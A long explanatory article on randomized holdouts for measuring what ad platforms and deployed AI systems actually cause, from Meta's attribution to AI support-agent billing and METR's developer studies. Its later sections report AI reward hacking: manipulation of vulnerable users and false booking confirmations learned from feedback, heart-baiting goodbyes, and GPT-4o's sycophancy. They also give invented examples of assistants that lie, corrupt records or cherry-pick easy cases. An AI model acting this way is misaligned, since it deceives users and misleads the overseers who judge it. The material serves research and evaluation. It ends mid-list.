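| Campaigns from 2020, predicted from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Travel companies | 0.81 | 0.56 |
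| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Campaigns aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The figure for small advertisers is based on only 55 results. The drop from 2019 to 2020 is more worrying than it looks, because the data cover only about four months. The model lost a quarter of its accuracy between late 2019 and early 2020, perhaps because of the holiday season.

The 0.72 for new advertisers is probably a better guide than the headline 0.88. One campaign can supply several results, so the model behind the 0.88 may have learned from a campaign's page views before predicting its purchases. PIE also needs many experiments. Its R² was 0.37 with 50 results and 0.72 with 400, so few advertisers could build such a model alone.

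The researchers' simulations also show that if campaigns with high baseline rates tend to have low lifts, the two can cancel out, leaving almost no information about lift in the overall conversion rate.

Amazon uses a version of PIE in its attribution system. Two of the three researchers hold appointments at Amazon, and the third works at Meta. They say Meta's incremental attribution setting, which Meta developed independently, uses similar methods.

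### Meta's incremental attribution

PIE only measures campaigns after they have run, while Meta's setting also uses predicted lift to choose who sees the ads. Meta's documentation, quoted by Social Media Today, describes models "that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad". Meta trains these models on its advertisers' past lift tests. In AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta vice president Fred Leach contrasts the setting with a traditional lift test, which needs a holdout. Advertisers only have to switch the setting on. Meta made it available worldwide in June 2025, according to PPC Land (2025).

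Meta has published several estimates of the benefit. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reported an early estimate of a 20% average improvement. *Building a suite of truth* puts it at 46%, based on 37 lift studies with 30 advertisers between July and October 2024. In January 2026, Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* reported that the latest model produced 24% more incremental conversions than standard attribution. By then the setting accounted for several billion dollars of advertising a year.

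The 46% figure is hard to interpret. Meta included only studies in which at least one version of the campaign had a statistically significant effect, and small tests that pass such a filter tend to give exaggerated estimates. Meta also does not explain how it averaged the results. If the new setting doubled the return in one test and halved it in another, the ratios would be 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like a 25% gain, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, meaning no difference.

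The most useful outside comparison is *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) by Haus, a company that sells incrementality tests. It uses experiments, not Meta's reports, to compare the incremental return on ad spend under the two settings, and gives geometric means with 80% intervals. A ratio above 1 favors incremental attribution.

| Tests | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
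|---|---|---|
| All brands | 0.80 (0.58 to 1.10) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.43) |
| Brands that sell only directly to consumers | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| Brands that also sell in other ways | 0.76 | 1.02 |

In the first year, the setting meant to find incremental customers probably found fewer of them per dollar. Haus' earlier guide, *Optimizing Meta Ads*, reported that the setting won only 43% of direct comparisons. In the second year, it was clearly ahead overall but about even for brands with other sales channels. Meta introduced its newer model during the second period, which may explain part of the improvement, though Haus does not settle on one cause.

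Some of the change comes from which brands ran tests. If the overall figures are simple geometric means, the share of tests run by brands that sell only directly to consumers rose from about a quarter to about 70%. With the earlier mix, the second-year ratio would have been about 1.10 instead of 1.26. Some of Haus's comparisons also match a brand's test of the new setting with its separate tests of the old one, so the season or the ads may have differed. Haus profits when advertisers doubt the platforms' figures, but here it reversed a conclusion that had been unfavorable to Meta.

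### When predicted lift becomes the target

A model of lift is still a proxy reward. Training an optimizer on it should bring the reward closer to what the shop wants, but it also gives the optimizer new errors to exploit.

In the Meta experiments, each additional last-click conversion per dollar was associated with about 0.69 additional incremental conversions per dollar. If a platform used this relationship as its reward, the optimizer could gain 1,000 last-click conversions by showing more ads to regular customers who would have bought anyway. The model would predict 690 more incremental conversions, but the true number would be zero. The relationship held while optimizers were choosing audiences for other reasons, and it fails once an optimizer chooses them to raise the prediction. PIE uses more information than last-click conversions, but the same problem can arise with any input that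 an optimizer can change without causing sales.

Gordon and colleagues state that PIE assumes the relationship between a campaign's characteristics and its lift is the same in the experiments as in the campaigns to which the platform applies the model. Using the predictions as a reward could itself break that assumption.

Random errors in lift estimates can also mislead an optimizer. If 1,000 groups of people all have a true lift of 1 percentage point, and a model's estimates have a standard error of 1 point, about 23 groups will have estimates above 3 points by chance. If the optimizer advertises only to those groups, the ads will produce less than a third of the predicted extra sales. A platform can reduce this problem by pulling extreme estimates toward the average, as Google's Bayesian method does for lift tests.

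With Meta's setting, the advertiser sees incremental conversions that Meta's models have estimated. If those models overestimate lift for a group of people, the optimizer buys more ads for that group and the report shows more incremental conversions. The advertiser can't discover the error from the report, because the report is based on the same predictions.

Some platforms use a cruder substitute for lift, the number of customers new to a brand. AdExchanger's *Beware The Platform Incrementality Trap* points out that platforms generally look back only one year, so someone who replaces the same brand of walking shoes every 18 months counts as new each time. An optimizer rewarded for finding new customers could do well by targeting people whose old shoes are about to wear out. It would again get credit for sales that would have happened anyway, and the "new customer" label would make this harder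 to notice.

### Permanent holdouts

A single test shows how the optimizer performed before the shop changed its reward. To find out whether the change worked, the shop has to measure lift again under the new reward and keep measuring it as the optimizer learns.

Early results can be misleading. In Haus's *The Meta Report*, Meta's automated Advantage+ campaigns did 9% better than manually managed ones at the halfway point of the experiments, but 12% worse by the end. Meta offers incremental attribution for day-to-day decisions, but advises advertisers to run lift tests when they set budgets across platforms, typically every quarter. Product Madness, a mobile games company featured in Meta's guide, runs ten tests a quarter and uses the results to correct its attribution model.

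A small permanent holdout can be cheap. Suppose the lift-based bidder can reach 10,000 new browsers a week at 1 dollar per ad, and the shop holds out a random 5%. Each ad would have earned 1.60 dollars in gross profit, so each held-out person costs the shop 60 cents, or 300 dollars a week for all 500. The ads break even at a lift of 2.5 points. After four weeks, the standard error is about 0.46 points, so the shop has about a 90% chance of confirming that the ads are profitable if the true lift is 4 points. If the lift has fallen to 1 point, the shop has a similar chance of detecting that the ads lose money. The shop should look at each period separately, since a yearly average could hide a recent fall.

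Frequent checks bring more false alarms. If the ads exactly break even and the shop tests them 13 times a year at the 5% significance level, it has about a 49% chance of wrongly finding a profit or loss at least once. Using a 0.4% level for each check would reduce that to about 5%, but the shop would then need more people to detect a real change.

The shop should not train the optimizer on the same holdout it uses to judge it, because overfitting would make the predictions look more accurate than they are. It can train the optimizer on one randomized group and test it on another.

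Some ads should also go to people the model rejects. Withholding ads from the people it selects shows whether they are persuadable, but not whether the model is overlooking more persuadable people. Suppose the bidder stops showing ads to loyal customers, and the shop later launches a product they haven't heard of. Their lift would rise, but the shop could detect this only by showing ads to some of them at random.

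Gordon and colleagues propose that platforms use a "shadow mode", in which small experiments run continuously without advertisers' involvement. The platform could add tests where it has little data, such as for a new ad format, and retrain its model on recent results. It would also no longer rely on advertisers who volunteer for tests and may not be typical, though it would still be checking its own work.

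### Who should run the test

A company that sells ads benefits when its own measurements show that the ads work. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that ads brought in $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion in revenue that quarter. This does not mean that Meta's tests are dishonest, and the balance checks described earlier suggest that its random assignment works. But Meta also chooses which conversions to count, how to model them and which studies to publish. Its recommended multiplier of at least 1.45 supports spending more on Meta ads.

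Honest mistakes are also a risk. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed a bug that had affected conversion figures in its lift tests for about a year. Gordon and colleagues avoided the bug because they took their data from an earlier stage of the measurement process, which ordinary advertisers cannot access.

One advertiser told AdExchanger that TikTok's lift test had shown excellent results at first, but that they then faded. He believed TikTok had gotten easy conversions from people who were new to TikTok but not to the brand. He found AppLovin's ad product steadier and suspected this was because outside companies measured its results. This is one advertiser's impression, and the two products may have performed differently for other reasons.

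An outside tester can still have a conflict of interest. A company that sells tests has a reason to find that advertisers need more of them, and an agency that earns a percentage of ad spending has a reason to report that the ads work. The advertiser loses money if the answer is wrong, so it has the strongest reason to want a correct one, although a marketing manager whose budget depends on the result may not share that reason.

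The advertiser usually needs the platform to withhold ads from particular people and log ghost ads, but it can handle the rest of the test itself. It can set the length of the test and the main outcome in advance, count purchases in its own order database, and have someone outside the marketing team calculate the lift. If privacy rules prevent the platform from revealing who was in each group, the advertiser can occasionally run a regional test. This is less precise than withholding ads from individuals, but it doesn't depend on the platform's assignments, conversion counts or model of lift.

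## Running holdouts on deployed AI systems

Companies that sell AI agents for customer support increasingly charge for each problem an agent resolves. Like an attributed conversion, a billed resolution doesn't show what the customer would have done without the agent. A company that buys such an agent can use a randomized holdout to measure how many extra problems the agent solves. The same method can test whether AI saves workers as much time as they think it does.

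### How vendors count resolutions

Intercom's pricing page lists a charge of $0.99 per outcome for its support agent, Fin, at most once per conversation. The main kind of outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or gets an answer and then stays silent for 24 hours. A frustrated customer who leaves after getting an answer therefore adds $0.99 to the bill. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a human, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The terms don't mention a refund if the customer phones or starts a new conversation instead. For sales teams, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria, so the bill depends on Fin's own classifications.

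Zendesk waits 72 hours and then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent met the customer's request. It calls resolutions that pass this check "verified" and the rest "contained". TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reported in May 2026 that Zendesk would charge only for requests its AI had successfully resolved. The transcript can show that an agent never answered the question, but not whether a promised refund arrived or whether the customer would have found the answer anyway.

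HubSpot has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation since April 14, 2026. It previously charged $1.00 for every conversation, according to MarTech's *HubSpot moves to outcome-based pricing for some Breeze AI agents* (2026). HubSpot says its agent resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, the price of 100 conversations fell from $100 to $32.50. But HubSpot is now paid for a conversation only if it counts as resolved.

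### A holdout for a support agent

A company can test a support agent in five steps:

1. Write down the success that the vendor credits to the agent, including any time limit.
2. Decide what held-out customers will get instead.
3. Randomly assign customers before the agent sees their requests, and keep each customer in the same group for the whole test. Assigning conversations separately would let a customer who comes back switch groups.
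4. Measure whether problems were solved in the same way for both groups, using records that the agent does not write.
5. Compare everyone as assigned, including customers who gave up and those whom the agent passed to someone else.

Suppose a shop lets 10,000 customers talk to an agent and sends another 1,000, chosen at random, to its help pages. Each customer has one problem. The vendor credits the agent with 6,000 resolutions. A week later, the shop asks everyone in both groups whether the problem is solved, and everyone answers. In the agent group, 52% say yes, compared with 45% in the held-out group, where many customers found the answer themselves or received their late parcels.

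The lift is 7 percentage points, so the agent caused about 700 resolutions. The non-incremental share is 1 − 700 ÷ 6,000, or about 88%. At $0.99 per credited resolution, the shop pays $5,940, or about $8.49 for each extra problem solved. With only 1,000 customers held out, the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from about 3.8 to 10.2 points, which puts the non-incremental share between 83% and 94%.

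In advertising, an attributed sale is usually at least a real sale, but a credited resolution may not be a solved problem. Only 5,200 customers in the agent's group had their problems solved, so at least 800 of the 6,000 credited resolutions were false. Suppose that 1,200 of the 4,000 customers without a credited resolution also solved their problems. The credited resolutions then break down as follows, if the agent affected only the conversations it got credit for:

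| What happened to the customer | Credited resolutions |
|---|---|
| The problem was still unsolved after a week | 2,000 |
| The customer would have solved it without the agent | 3,300 |
| The agent made the difference | 700 |

A stricter definition of a resolution could remove the 2,000 from the bill, but finding the 3,300 requires a comparison with customers who did not have the agent.

Many customers ignore surveys, and the share who answer may differ between groups. The shop can also check refunds and orders, and count repeat contacts by phone, email and chat. The agent's own logs are a poor substitute for these checks. In a test described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a new version of an assistant offered to connect users to a human in 2.49% of its replies, down from 9.56%. Replies that transferred a user on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the rate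 at which users reached a human only fell from 8.56% to 8.20%. Anyone counting the assistant's replies would have greatly overestimated the drop in work for human staff.

### What customers would get without the agent

The 45% baseline applies to customers who had only the help pages. Other baselines would give very different results for the same agent and the same 6,000 credited resolutions. The figures for the older chatbot and the human are also invented.

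| What held-out customers get | Problems solved without the agent | Lift | Resolutions caused by the agent | Non-incremental share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages only | 45% | 7 points | 700 | 88% |
| An older chatbot | 50% | 2 points | 200 | 97% |
| A human | 58% | −6 points | −600 | 110% |

The right baseline is whatever the shop would offer if it canceled the agent. If that is human staff, the agent solves 600 fewer problems than they would but may still be worth keeping. At $5 per conversation, human staff would cost $50,000, which is $44,060 more than the agent. The shop therefore saves about $73 for each additional unsolved problem, and it should keep the agent if each one costs less than that in refunds and lost customers.

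Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments from 2023 and 2024 at an online retailer, each with its own baseline. A chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with held-out customers who got only an automatic message saying that no service was available. Adding AI-generated product descriptions to human-written ones raised sales by 2% to 3%. AI had no detectable effect in some of the retailer's advertising, where the alternative was human-written text. The baselines are only part of the reason these results differ, since the tasks differed too. The models tested are now old, and by 2025 the retailer was using AI in more than 60 applications.

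*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test in which every system had the same task, answering questions about a referral program at the company T-Tech. Over nine days, the researchers randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of five systems and measured the share of conversations that closed without a human. The chosen agent closed 84.4% of its conversations this way.

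| Alternative system | Share closed | Chosen agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The existing bot, which followed fixed scripts | 63.3% | 21.1 points |
| The same underlying model, trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 itself | 85.2% | −0.8 points |

The agent is much better than the old bot and about as good as what T-Tech could have bought from OpenAI. T-Tech preferred its own agent because it wanted to control costs and avoid relying on an outside supplier.

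### Closed conversations and solved problems

T-Tech then compared the chosen agent with the old bot for eight days, in about 17,500 conversations each. The agent closed 80.8% without a human, and the bot closed 63.3%. If a vendor had charged for every closure, 78% of the bill would have been for conversations the old bot would also have closed.

Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contact separately because a closed conversation may leave the problem unsolved. Within five days, 39.8% of the agent's customers made contact again, compared with 42.7% of the bot's. Per 1,000 conversations, the agent closed 175 more than the bot without a human, but only 29 fewer led to another contact. Neither difference measures how many more problems the agent solved, because some people come back about something else and others give up and don't return.

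Other outcomes also suggest that the agent was better than the bot. Human staff spent 30.4% less time per customer. Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's interactions they checked, compared with 25.9% of the bot's. Satisfaction ratings were slightly lower with the agent, but the difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than one in ten of the agent's conversations were rated.

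This test also shows why a short time limit on resolutions is risky. Only 21.9% of the agent's customers returned within 24 hours, and nearly half of those who returned within five days did so after the first day. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports randomized tests of five more support agents, in which the agents raised customer satisfaction compared with an older support system.

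*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba with a human-only comparison group. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers to two groups. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled standardized requests, and took over when it had trouble. Workers in the other group handled every chat themselves. The company had classified only 5.8% of the chats as suitable for the agent.

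For those chats, the agent and its supervisors were 16.8% faster. Their customers were about as likely as those served by human workers alone to contact Alibaba again about the same problem within seven days, so the arrangement probably solved no more problems. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. A vendor could have credited the agent with thousands of resolutions. By this baseline, human workers would have reached nearly all of them without it, but Alibaba would still have saved time. The agent was an early one, and Alibaba gave it to all its workers the day after the test, which ended the comparison.

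### Agents that choose their cases

Charging per resolution gives a vendor a reason to prefer easy requests. In the following invented example, the vendor earns $0.99 for each problem it solves and spends $0.45 on computing for every conversation, whether or not it solves the problem.

| | Password resets | Billing disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the agent | 92% | 40% |
| Solved without it | 88% | 20% |
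| Lift | 4 points | 20 points |
| Vendor's expected revenue per conversation | $0.91 | $0.40 |
| Vendor's expected profit per conversation | $0.46 | −$0.05 |

An agent trained to maximize this profit would favor password resets and turn away billing disputes, although it helps five times as much with the disputes. An ad optimizer favors loyal customers for the same reason.

If half of all requests are disputes and the agent turns them away, its success rate on the conversations it handles rises from 66% to 92%, but its lift across all customers falls from 12 points to 2. A shop that compared the agent's 92% with the 54% of held-out customers who solved their problems would calculate a lift of 38 points. To avoid this mistake, the shop has to count the customers the agent turned away.

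None of the tests above documents a deployed agent behaving this way. The nearest evidence comes from experiments at T-Tech, where researchers trained one version of their agent on conversations generated by GPT-5.5. When they removed examples containing unsupported statements, the share of the agent's written answers that a checker flagged fell from 19.5% to 13.6%. The agent also answered a smaller share of requests in writing, 60.2% instead of 70.5%, and ended more conversations without an answer.

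The filter had removed only written answers, so a larger share of the remaining examples ended the conversation in other ways. This was not a trick to improve the score, and the agent did make fewer errors overall, with flagged answers falling from about 14% of all requests to 8%. But part of the gain came from answering fewer requests, which the error rate alone does not show. The final agent was also rewarded for covering the facts customers needed. It answered 88.9% of requests, with an error rate of 8.6%.

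A company can also give its agent the easy cases. Alibaba sent its agent only standardized requests, so comparing the agent's results with human results on all chats would have been unfair to the humans. Wang and colleagues avoided that comparison because Alibaba labeled the chats in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the agent.

### How much time developers thought AI saved them

Users' impressions have the same weakness as a vendor's count, because someone who finishes a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested such guesses with a randomized experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

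They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large, established projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025 and reported how long each took, including changes after another developer had reviewed the work. The effect is

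$$S=\frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI not allowed}]}-1.$$

A negative value means that AI saves time.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought AI had cut it to 80, when it had actually raised it to 119. They could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), but they misjudged the difference AI made.

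The experiment therefore compares the benefit developers perceived with the tools' actual effect. It is not a case of reward hacking, because nothing suggests that the tools were optimizing for developers' opinions of their own speed.

With so few developers, the confidence interval is wide, running from 2% to 39% slower. The setting was also unusual, because the developers knew their code very well and the projects averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to the slowdown, along with unreliable AI output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn that AI could still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

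Other objections concern the design. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. Everyone knew whether AI was allowed, and the developers timed themselves. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for the developers' forecasts reduced the difference from 34% to 19%. The study also measured the effect of allowing AI, which may differ somewhat from the effect of using it. In the recordings that the researchers examined, developers did not use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Some developers also said that AI made the work less tiring, which measurements of time would not show.

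### When people refuse to work without AI

AI coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025, and METR began a second experiment in August of that year. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that allowing AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

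METR regards these figures as very weak evidence about the size of the effect, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

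Keeping tasks out of a randomized trial can hide a benefit of AI. In an invented example, a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six, saving 20% overall. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, AI saves only half an hour on the remaining seven, or 7%. Randomization still gives a correct answer for those seven tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

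An outside reanalysis fits this pattern. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind they were most likely to hold back. A separate problem from refusals was that developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

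METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules, and fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing tasks themselves. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more reason to refuse to take part, and the result would be less precise.

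METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but adds little value if the chart was worth only an hour's effort. Epoch AI similarly argues that estimates of how long engineers would need to reproduce AI-assisted code by hand overstate the time saved, because the engineers would have written less of it without AI.

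There are good reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least ten times. It could find public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, a period when METR's experiment found that AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, since the groups were different and value is not the same as speed, but the gap does suggest that surveys cannot replace experiments.

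Experiments are also getting more expensive because researchers have to pay participants for the extra time they spend on tasks without AI, and that extra time grows as AI saves more. METR suggests asking people what they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, then withdrawing it from some of them. A real chance of losing access would give people a reason to answer carefully. If METR chose those people at random from everyone who accepted the terms, they would also form a holdout group, but it would exclude anyone who refused them.

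### Whether it is fair to withhold a useful system

A company often doesn't know whether its AI system helps until it tests it, so a holdout may protect people from a worse service. In Alibaba's 2024 test, customers preferred chats with human workers to chats with the AI agent. A company that released such an agent to everyone without a test could have missed this.

Withholding a system becomes harder to justify as the evidence that it works grows and as more depends on it. Sending some customers to a human instead of a chatbot for two weeks does them little harm. But it would be very hard to defend withholding a system that detects medical emergencies once good trials have shown that it saves lives.

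To reduce the harm, a company should keep its ordinary service available to the held-out group and decide in advance what result would end the test early. If the stakes are high, it should also ask for consent. It can exempt urgent cases before assigning anyone, though the result will then not apply to those cases. If a held-out person later needs the system, the company should provide it and still count that person in the holdout for the analysis.

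A company can compare a new model with the previous one, as T-Tech did with its bot, without withholding anything people already have. This shows whether the upgrade was worthwhile, but not whether customers needed an agent at all.

A holdout can also delay access instead of denying it. In January 2024, Alibaba introduced an AI assistant for its customer-service workers and tested it on 5,940 new recruits, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). A randomly chosen group got the assistant four weeks before the rest. The day after the test, Alibaba made it available to everyone.

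A company can also stagger an agent's release in random order. If it has 40 support teams and gives the agent to ten more each month, it can compare 10 teams that have the agent with 30 that don't in the first month, 20 with 20 in the second, and 30 with 10 in the third. Comparing teams within the same month prevents a seasonal rise in easy requests from looking like an effect of the agent. If the company can't install the agent everywhere at once, a random order may also be the fairest. From the fourth month, every team has the agent, so the company can't measure effects that take more than three months to appear.

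If the company cannot withhold the system at all, it can randomly encourage people to use it. Suppose every customer may use a support agent, but a random half see a prominent invitation. In the invited group, 50% use the agent, compared with 20% of the others, and 2.1 percentage points more of the invited customers solve their problems. The invitation changed the behavior of 30% of customers, so the agent's effect on them is

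$$\frac{2.1}{0.50-0.20}=7\text{ points}.$$

This is an instrumental variables estimate, like the one Lewis and Wong obtain from random bids. It assumes that the invitation helps only by leading people to use the agent. If the invitation also contained a link to the help pages, some customers would solve their problems there, and the estimate would wrongly attribute those solutions to the agent. It also assumes that the invitation doesn't discourage anyone from using the agent.

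Encouragement needs a much larger test. With a baseline of 45%, detecting a 7-point difference with 80% power takes about 800 people per group, but detecting a 2.1-point difference takes about 8,800. The result also applies only to people whose behavior the invitation changed, not to the 20% who would have used the agent anyway. Similarly, METR's experiment could not measure the effect of AI on developers who refused to work without it.

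## Harmful strategies that a holdout counts as success

A randomized holdout measures how much of an outcome a system caused, but not how. If an AI support agent talks customers out of valid refund claims, more conversations may close without a human than in the holdout, and the company would record the difference as lift.

### Three ways to inflate a reward

In an invented example, a streaming service rewards a chat assistant for every subscriber who renews. It lets 10,000 subscribers use the assistant and holds out another 10,000, of whom 6,000 renew. The service tries three versions of the assistant. The first chats with people who have already decided to renew and gets credit for their renewals. The second falsely tells people that canceling costs 50 dollars. The third edits the database to show some canceled accounts as renewed.

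Renewals are the proxy. The service really wants subscribers who have paid and who, a month later, are glad they stayed.

| How the assistant raises its score | Lift in recorded renewals | Lift in paying subscribers who are glad they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Takes credit for renewals that would have happened anyway | 0 | 0 |
| Causes renewals by lying | +600 | −200 |
| Corrupts the record | +600 | 0, if someone else collects the data |

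The holdout exposes the first assistant whichever outcome the service measures, as long as the service counts that outcome the same way in both groups. The lie does cause 600 renewals, so a holdout that measures renewals counts it as a success. The harm appears only in the last column, where the result is negative because some people who would have renewed happily find out about the lie.

The false entries also look like 600 extra renewals until someone compares them with bank payments. Fake orders corrupt advertising records in the same way. If the assistant could also edit the survey answers and payment records, neither column would be reliable.

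Whether a method counts as reward hacking depends on what the owner would accept. A service willing to lie to its subscribers would accept the second assistant, and its holdout would not protect them.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if its reward was their approval. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and had other language models play the users. The training repeated four steps:

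1. The model talks with thousands of simulated users.
2. The simulated users rate its replies, and the researchers label the best conversations thumbs-up and the worst thumbs-down.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.
4. The updated model returns to the first step, until its ratings stop rising.

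The researchers created four settings in which some users might reward bad behavior. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use in a therapy chat, claim that failed travel bookings had gone through, leave out the dangers when people asked whether to try something harmful, and agree with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior.

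At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behavior. The researchers then changed the therapy chat so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background information, and the information did not have to describe them as gullible. The model encouraged these users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

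The researchers tried two main fixes. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the manipulative model scored about the same on them as the original.

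The second fix used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. It often helped more, but in the booking setting it made the problem harder to see. The trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

If the company measured success by thumbs-up ratings, a holdout could show both booking strategies as improvements. Counting issued tickets instead would reveal the lie. To detect the discouragement, the company would also have to check whether held-out customers booked their trips some other way, because people who have given up on a trip have no failed booking to complain about.

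All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to manipulate. The researchers also describe the setting about trying something harmful as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but they don't show how many real users would reward such behavior.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

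Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report a test with real users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users can react to a message with a heart, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, then added its predictions to the reward for a version of Llama 3, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

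| | No reward for hearts | Moderate reward | Strong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the strongest reward began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions rewarded for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

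The training really did increase hearts, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. Someone who looked only at hearts would have chosen the version with the strongest reward. The harm appeared in the helpfulness score, which came from a separate model trained on paid reviewers' judgments.

The goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in the heart rate. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, increasing the share of such replies by 2.1 percentage points would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

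Some of this may be real improvement. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to use the chatbot in their second week, but this is only a correlation, and coming back doesn't prove that the chatbot helped them. The researchers thought the version with the moderate reward was a good balance. Its 9.7% gain was barely statistically significant, and their calculation treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

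### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

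Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test of versions of the model on a small number of users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The results suggested that people liked the new version, and most automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to release the update based on the positive results from users.

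Users may well have preferred the new model, as the test indicated. But thumbs-up ratings were part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. OpenAI has not published the test's figures.

By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

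OpenAI then said it would:

- add evaluations for sycophancy to its release process
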